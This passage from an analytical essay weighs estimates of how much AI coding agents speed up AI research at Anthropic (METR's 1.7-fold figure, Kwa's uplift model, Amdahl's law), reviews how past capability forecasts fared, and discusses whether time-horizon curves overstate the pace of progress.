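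The 1.7 is also very uncertain. METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so if AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, as METR guesses, AI's effect is between 1.2 and 2.1. If the overall speed-up is 2 but AI accounts for only half of the extra speed, its effect is 1.3. AI's share could easily be that low if Anthropic was partly catching up on a training method, as nostalgebraist suggested.

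An effect of 1.3 would have surprised the forecasters much less. The update is a reasonable response to METR's central estimate, but such a large change based on one partly redacted assessment could be reversed just as quickly.

### From faster coding to faster research

An increase in coding speed doesn't translate directly into faster research. Suppose that half of research time is coding and that coding becomes ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

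1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

Even if coding took no time at all, the factor would be only 2.

In July 2026, Kwa argued that AI coding agents had probably already made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Each day, contributors were adding eight times as much code to the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code beyond twice the earlier amount would be useless, because the other work would limit progress. So either researchers now use code in place of some of the other work, or much of the extra code is worth little.

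Kwa starts with the first possibility. A researcher who can write code cheaply might run five experiments instead of spending a day deciding which one to run. A standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, allows for this kind of substitution. If coding took a share *β* of researchers' time before AI and code output has grown by a factor *M*, their productivity grows by

*M*^*β* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

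The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Nobody knows its exact value for code and other research work, but Kwa shows that the answer hardly depends on it.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
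| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to that work, so only an enormous speed-up could produce eight times the code. A smaller speed-up is enough when code is a good substitute, because they then spend most of their time coding. These effects almost cancel out.

A more serious doubt about the calculation is that AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who used AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate, leaves 4.4 times as much code. With that figure, researcher uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model where AI helps less with important code.

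Kwa replies that output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models aren't much wordier, so verbosity can't explain most of the later increase.

It could still include a lot of code that researchers wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also write more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun. Some of Anthropic's code goes into commercial products, which may do little for its research. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

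A colleague of Kwa's at METR suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code and an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa still considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate of the uplift. The argument shows that the simple bottleneck calculation can be too pessimistic when researchers can change how they work. But a count of merged lines is too weak to distinguish an uplift of 1.6 from 2.5.

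If researchers became 2.5 times as productive, progress would speed up by less than that, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula in which the speed of progress grows with researcher productivity to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires making them about 3.5 times as productive. By the same formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic requires researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive. That is close to Kwa's estimate, but above the 1.4 to 2 times as much value that the median respondents reported in METR's survey of technical workers.

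### How past forecasts have done

Some forecasts made before 2026 underestimated progress, and others overestimated it. METR's original trend, with horizons doubling every seven months, reached one-month tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. The latest extrapolation reaches even longer tasks in mid-2027. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back at a fast scenario in which horizons might have reached eight hours by August 2025, but the actual figure was a little over two hours.

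The accelerating curve in "AI 2027" was also too fast at first. A reply in tdo's thread noted that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August, so horizons would have had to double more than three times in under five months to reach four hours.

In a rough poll in late 2025, ten to twelve METR staff forecast the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32, which suggests a median a little above 20. In January, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra had added a few hours in case growth had sped up.

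Opus 4.6 soon made that median look too low. It solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. If the best horizon in November was about 40 hours, the January median of 24 hours was too low and the March guess will probably prove too high. Both errors are small when measured in time, because at a 3.6-month doubling time the horizon grows from 24 to 40 hours in less than three months and from 40 to 100 in about five.

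The 40-hour figure comes from a new suite in which most of the human times are estimates, so it can't settle the matter precisely. METR's staff had predicted about a 40% chance that their question would have no clear answer, because METR might not have enough long tasks to report a comparable number.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), also a self-assessment, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in "AI 2027", a figure later revised to 75%. By August, the AI 2027 group's estimate was 70–90%. Yet the 1.7-fold speed-up inferred from METR's assessment is five months ahead of the scenario. If both comparisons are right, AI is helping research more at a given level of benchmark performance than the scenario assumed. Alternatively, the 1.7 estimate may be too high.

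Forecasters have also revised their forecasts a lot. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an automated coder was late 2029 at the start of 2026, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but a median that moves two years in eight months is a poor basis for a plan that depends on a particular year.

### Does a steeper curve mean faster progress?

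Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does, where going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right on a maths test probably knows more maths than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better at maths.

Lewis gives the example of time horizons, which rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that increase was a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is absurd. On METR's suite, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points of tasks solved, so the same results can look steady when plotted as scores and explosive when plotted as minutes.

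Lewis suspects that the explosion partly reflects how long people take on harder tasks. The time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so if a model improved by equal steps in difficulty, the human time needed for the tasks it can complete would grow exponentially.

Even the speed-up in 2024 might come from the tests rather than from faster progress. The easiest quarter of METR's suite consists mostly of single steps, while later tasks string many steps together. An agent that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it 82% of the time. Longer tasks magnify small improvements, so steady progress would appear to accelerate once models reached those tasks. Something similar may have happened to the ECI, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

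Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. It fits Epoch AI's finding of no speed-up on WeirdML, which separates models less sharply. But Epoch AI's own suggestion that companies had focused their training elsewhere also fits that finding.

The argument barely weakens a simple extrapolation. Predicting when horizons will reach 200 hours requires the trend to stay regular, but it doesn't require each doubling to represent the same amount of intelligence. The choice of scale still matters, because a trend that is straight on a logarithmic scale is curved on a linear one. The best horizon rose from about five hours to 40 in the year to November 2026. If it kept adding 35 hours a year, it would take more than four and a half years to reach 200, instead of eight months if it kept doubling. The data since 2019 clearly fit doubling better than constant yearly gains, although they can't guarantee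 that the doubling will continue.

Unequal steps are a bigger problem for claims about the pace of progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast relies heavily on the company's own version of the ECI. Gaining points twice as fast means twice the progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. METR also used interviews and internal data, so its conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the index, but the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated from it has the same problem.

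Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. The AI Futures Project has moved toward them by adding uplift and revenue to its model. In August, all three of its methods gave similar dates for an automated coder. Uplift has a meaningful unit, since an uplift of 2 means doing the same work in half the time. But most recent estimates come from asking people how much faster they work, and METR's 2025 trial showed that such impressions can be very wrong.
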